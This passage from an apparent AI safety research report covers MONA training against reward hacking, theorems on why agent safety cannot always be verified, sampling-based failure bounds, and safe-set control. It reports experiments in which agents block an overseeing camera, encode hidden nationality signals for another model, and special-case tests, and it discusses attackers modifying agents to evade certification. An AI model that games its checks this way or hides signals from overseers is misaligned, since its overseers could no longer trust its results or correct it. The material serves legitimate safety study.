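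The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent earns 1 unit of reward for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 units per step. A camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push both into the hole. Doing so increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps (own calculation). Agents that optimised over only one step, with an accurate approval signal, did the task as intended, while agents with longer optimisation horizons learned to block the camera.

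A short horizon can also hurt performance. When the experimenters added noise to the approval signal in the grid world, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but a designer would have to find that horizon without knowing in advance which hacks are possible.

The method works only if approval is independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a model completed each episode, and the first step's approval depended on how good the resulting decision was. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen model acted on it. Optimising for one step did not prevent this hack because the reward still carried information about later outcomes.

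MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Designers therefore need to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that no single step can do unacceptable damage. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents.

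The method can also rule out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. They proposed the method for more capable agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

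## Proving and checking safety over bounded and unbounded runs

The theorems so far concern agents built to a known design. An operator may instead have a finished agent, perhaps one that an attacker has modified, and want to know whether it will ever misbehave. No procedure can answer this for every agent if the run has no limit, but limiting the run makes the question answerable.

### Why no procedure can check every agent

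In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Nayebi applies this result about the *halting problem* to agents. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that runs $P$ and does nothing else until $P$ stops, then misbehaves. This agent eventually misbehaves if and only if $P$ stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent will ever misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

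Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction earlier in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), with a program that runs $P$ and then harms people. They conclude that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle, because such a system could run any program.

However, the theorem uses a strict definition of containment, in which the control procedure must block a program if it would harm people and allow it in every other case. A procedure that blocks everything is safe, and one that allows only programs with a proof of safety is safe and may also be useful. The theorem rules out neither, and it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe (own argument).

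A second proof, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), uses an agent that runs the predictor on its own code. The agent asks its computer to run a dangerous program if the prediction is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe", so the prediction is wrong either way.

If a program ever performs a forbidden action, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no comparable check can confirm the safety of every safe program. For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehave if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$, so the program passes every feasible test.

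Pérez-Acle also shows that any set of rules that certifies only safe programs fails to certify some safe program only slightly longer than the rules. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and acts unsafely if it finds one. Because the rules never certify an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but uncertified. Such programs are contrived, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest they are not typical. But an attacker who modifies an agent could create one deliberately (own argument).

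### Restricting the agents

According to Nayebi, designers can respond by restricting agents to a class whose safety is decidable, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on incentives, detection and response. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) favour the first. They point out that the theorems concern arbitrary AI systems, whereas designers can build a system from parts and operations already proved safe. They also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

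A neural network of fixed size always finishes its computation, so a verifier could in principle check its output for every possible input. For inputs of 100 characters at 8 bits each, there are $2^{800}$ cases, more than $10^{240}$ (own calculation). Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This works for any network, but somebody has to write a checker that detects every bad output.

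*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an agent which calls such a network in a loop may never stop, and that a counter limiting the number of calls solves this. It also stresses that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned. Such a system can do irreparable harm at its first step, or start something that continues after it stops (own argument).

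Alfonseca and colleagues do not expect restrictions to work for superintelligence. They argue that people would want such systems to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that this requires general-purpose programs that take the state of the world as input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes how two kinds of restriction limit an agent. If a monitor accepts only decisions expressible in a simple formal language, the agent loses all other options. If the agent must attach a proof of safety to each action, it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

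An agent restricted to a list of approved tools can still run any program if one of those tools is an interpreter, which runs programs it receives as data. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if designers limit the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools. All three limits are necessary. For example, an agent that can store numbers of any size can keep a growing counter and use it to simulate an arbitrary program for one more step each round.

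Even with all three limits, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The verifier also needs a definition of danger that it can check. If it identifies a dangerous program by its first $s$ steps, it misses a copy that wastes $s$ steps before doing the same thing.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, a verifier can check $H$ steps by running them. Pérez-Acle proves that no verifier that is always correct can be much faster in the worst case. A short program can run the verifier on itself and do the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so any answer the verifier gives about that program well before the $H$-step limit is wrong.

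A finite check can even show that a system will never misbehave. A system with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it is deterministic, then after $2^m$ steps it has repeated a state and will keep repeating the same cycle, so if it has not misbehaved by then, it never will. This check takes about a million steps for 20 bits, but about $10^{30}$ steps for 100 bits, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second (own calculation). The bit count must include the memory of everything the agent interacts with.

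For some very small programs, a much shorter run is enough. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss Turing machines with two symbols and five working states. When they wrote, the longest-running machine known to stop took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024, the online collaboration bbchallenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that no machine that stops takes longer. Any such machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after that many steps will therefore run forever.

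### What a sampling test can certify

Most agents and environments involve chance, so one clean run proves little. Nayebi states that a verifier can decide in *randomised polynomial time* whether an agent's probability of misbehaving within $H$ steps is exactly zero. That would mean a procedure using random numbers gives the right answer with high probability for every agent, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island" and suggests that these horizons can be as long as current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens.

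The procedure in the proof simulates many runs of $H$ steps. It records 1 for each run in which the agent misbehaves and 0 otherwise, adds random noise to each record to protect privacy, and averages the results. The agent passes if the average is below ¼.

This test does not detect whether the failure rate is zero. An agent that misbehaves in 10 percent of runs will almost certainly pass, because its average will be near 0.1 once there are enough runs for the noise to cancel out. The error bound in the proof is weaker still, since it shows only that the average is probably within ½ of the true rate. Under that bound, an agent that passes could fail in almost three quarters of its runs, and a perfectly safe agent could have an average of 0.4 and be rejected (own argument).

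A better test of this kind probably does not exist. Suppose an agent sets 50 switches at random and misbehaves only if the result satisfies a given logical formula. Its failure rate is zero exactly when no setting satisfies the formula. A fast way to check whether the rate is zero would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, and so every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible. If exactly one setting satisfies the formula, the agent fails about once in $10^{15}$ runs, and sampling is unlikely ever to reveal the failure (own argument).

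Sampling can instead be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability $p$ per run, it completes $N$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.001$ and $N=3{,}000$, that is just under 5 percent. A verifier who sees 3,000 runs without a failure can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million clean runs (own calculation).

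This conclusion holds only if the test runs have the same starting conditions and the same environment as the real ones. It also covers only the first $H$ steps, and the agent could still misbehave at step $H+1$. The operator can restart the agent and its environment after every $H$ steps so that the limit applies to each episode, but the risks still add up across episodes. Restarting the agent alone is not enough, because damage to the environment would carry over (own argument).

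### Planning with hidden information

Planning also becomes undecidable when the run has no limit. In a partially observable problem, the agent cannot see the state of its environment and must choose actions based on its observations. Over a fixed number of steps, it has finitely many plans. With two actions and two observations, there are $2^{1023}$ plans for ten steps (own calculation), so trying them all is impractical but possible in principle. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding how well the best plan does is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

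Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. Discounting makes an approximate answer possible because, by the truncation lemma, the agent needs to plan only one effective horizon ahead.

### Which objectives an agent can learn from finite data

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study which objectives an agent can learn with a guarantee when it does not know its environment and must learn from samples. The objectives are written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". The guarantee requires the agent to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose probability of meeting the objective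 is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

They prove that this is possible if and only if the objective is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has met it. "Stay out of state $q$ for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "never enter $q$" and "eventually reach $h$" are not, because the agent could always enter $q$ or reach $h$ later.

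The proof compares two environments. In both, the agent starts in state $g$ and has two actions. One action leads to $h$ with a small probability $p$ at each try, the other leads to $q$ with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The two environments differ only in which action leads where. The agent can distinguish them only by seeing a transition out of $g$, so the number of samples $N$ must satisfy

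$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,300 samples for $p=0.001$ and 2.3 million for $p=10^{-6}$ (own calculation). Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. But however small $p$ is, an agent that keeps choosing the wrong action eventually enters $q$ with probability 1.

For the 100-step objective, a very small $p$ is harmless because the wrong action leads to $q$ within 100 steps with probability at most $100p$. If the tolerance is 1 percent, the agent only needs to detect values of $p$ above about 0.0001. In 30,000 tries, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing a transition with that probability at least once (own calculation).

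Yang and colleagues allow the agent to return to the start at any time, so the difficulty does not come from traps it enters while learning. They ran several published algorithms on the two-environment example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The theorem does not apply if designers know enough about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability that can occur. Otherwise, they can use an algorithm that reports how far from optimal its policy might be, but that figure can be as high as 1, which guarantees nothing.

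### Safe sets

A verifier who knows how the environment works can sometimes prove that an agent will always stay safe by checking a single step. Suppose that from every state in a set of harmless states, some action is certain to keep the agent in the set. An agent that starts in the set and always takes such an action never leaves, because each step ends in a state where another such action is available. Control engineers call such a set a *control invariant set*, which this report shortens to *safe set*.

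The safe set is finite evidence for a claim about an endless run. This is consistent with the undecidability theorems, because some safe agents have no safe set that anyone can find or check. Pérez-Acle notes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. An operator could allow only agents that come with a safe set (own argument).

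An agent confined to a small safe set may be unable to do much. *Safe model predictive control* gives it more freedom. At every step, the planner searches for an $H$-step plan that causes no harm and ends inside the safe set. The agent takes the first action, and the planner plans again. If the planner finds nothing better, it can keep the rest of the old plan and add one action that stays inside the safe set, so once the agent has one acceptable plan, it always has another.

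Consider a cart heading towards the edge of a platform. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step, or keep it the same, and then moves at the new speed. The states where the cart is standing still on the platform form a safe set, because the cart can stay at speed 0. Suppose the cart is 18 metres from the edge at speed 5.

A planner that looks three steps ahead and checks only that the cart is still on the platform would let it accelerate, because the cart could move 6, 5 and 4 metres and still be 3 metres from the edge. But after the first move, the cart is 12 metres from the edge at speed 6 and cannot stop before the edge, since even with full braking it moves another $5+4+3+2+1=15$ metres.

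A planner that looks six steps ahead and requires the cart to be stationary at the end rejects this move. It allows the cart to keep its speed for one step and then brake, which takes $5+4+3+2+1+0=15$ metres and leaves 3 metres. With this rule, the cart never goes over the edge, however long it runs (own calculation).

The look-ahead now limits performance instead of safety. With a three-step look-ahead and the same end condition, the planner would never let the cart exceed speed 2, because the cart has to be standing still by the third step. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the cart does anything useful, since a cart that never moves also satisfies it. It also depends on an accurate model, because a cart with weaker brakes than modeled could still go over the edge (own argument).

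### Noise

A safe set can exist despite noise if the noise has a known limit. Suppose a drone must stay within 5 metres of a point on a line. At each step it can move up to 2 metres, and then a gust shifts it by up to 2 metres. If it starts within 5 metres and always moves towards the point, it stays within 5 metres, so those positions form a safe set. If gusts can reach 3 metres, a run of bad gusts pushes the drone 1 metre further out at every step, so there is no safe set of any size (own calculation).

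If the noise has no limit, even a much more agile drone has no safe set. Suppose that before every gust it can return exactly to the point, and that gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The probability of a gust of more than 5 metres is about 1 in 1.7 million at each step. The probability that the drone leaves the permitted range is 0.6 percent within 10,000 steps and 44 percent within a million steps, and it is certain to leave eventually. No other way of flying would lower these probabilities (own calculation).

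If the risk per step is constant, a verifier can at best bound the chance that the drone leaves its permitted range within $T$ steps, but under normally distributed noise a long run requires only a slightly wider range. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the range must extend 4.9 metres on each side for 10,000 steps, 5.7 metres for a million and 7.7 metres for a trillion (own calculation). These ranges are too narrow if large gusts are more common than the normal distribution predicts. A verifier can still bound the risk over an unbounded run if the agent can reach a state that noise cannot disturb, for example by landing the drone and tying it down.
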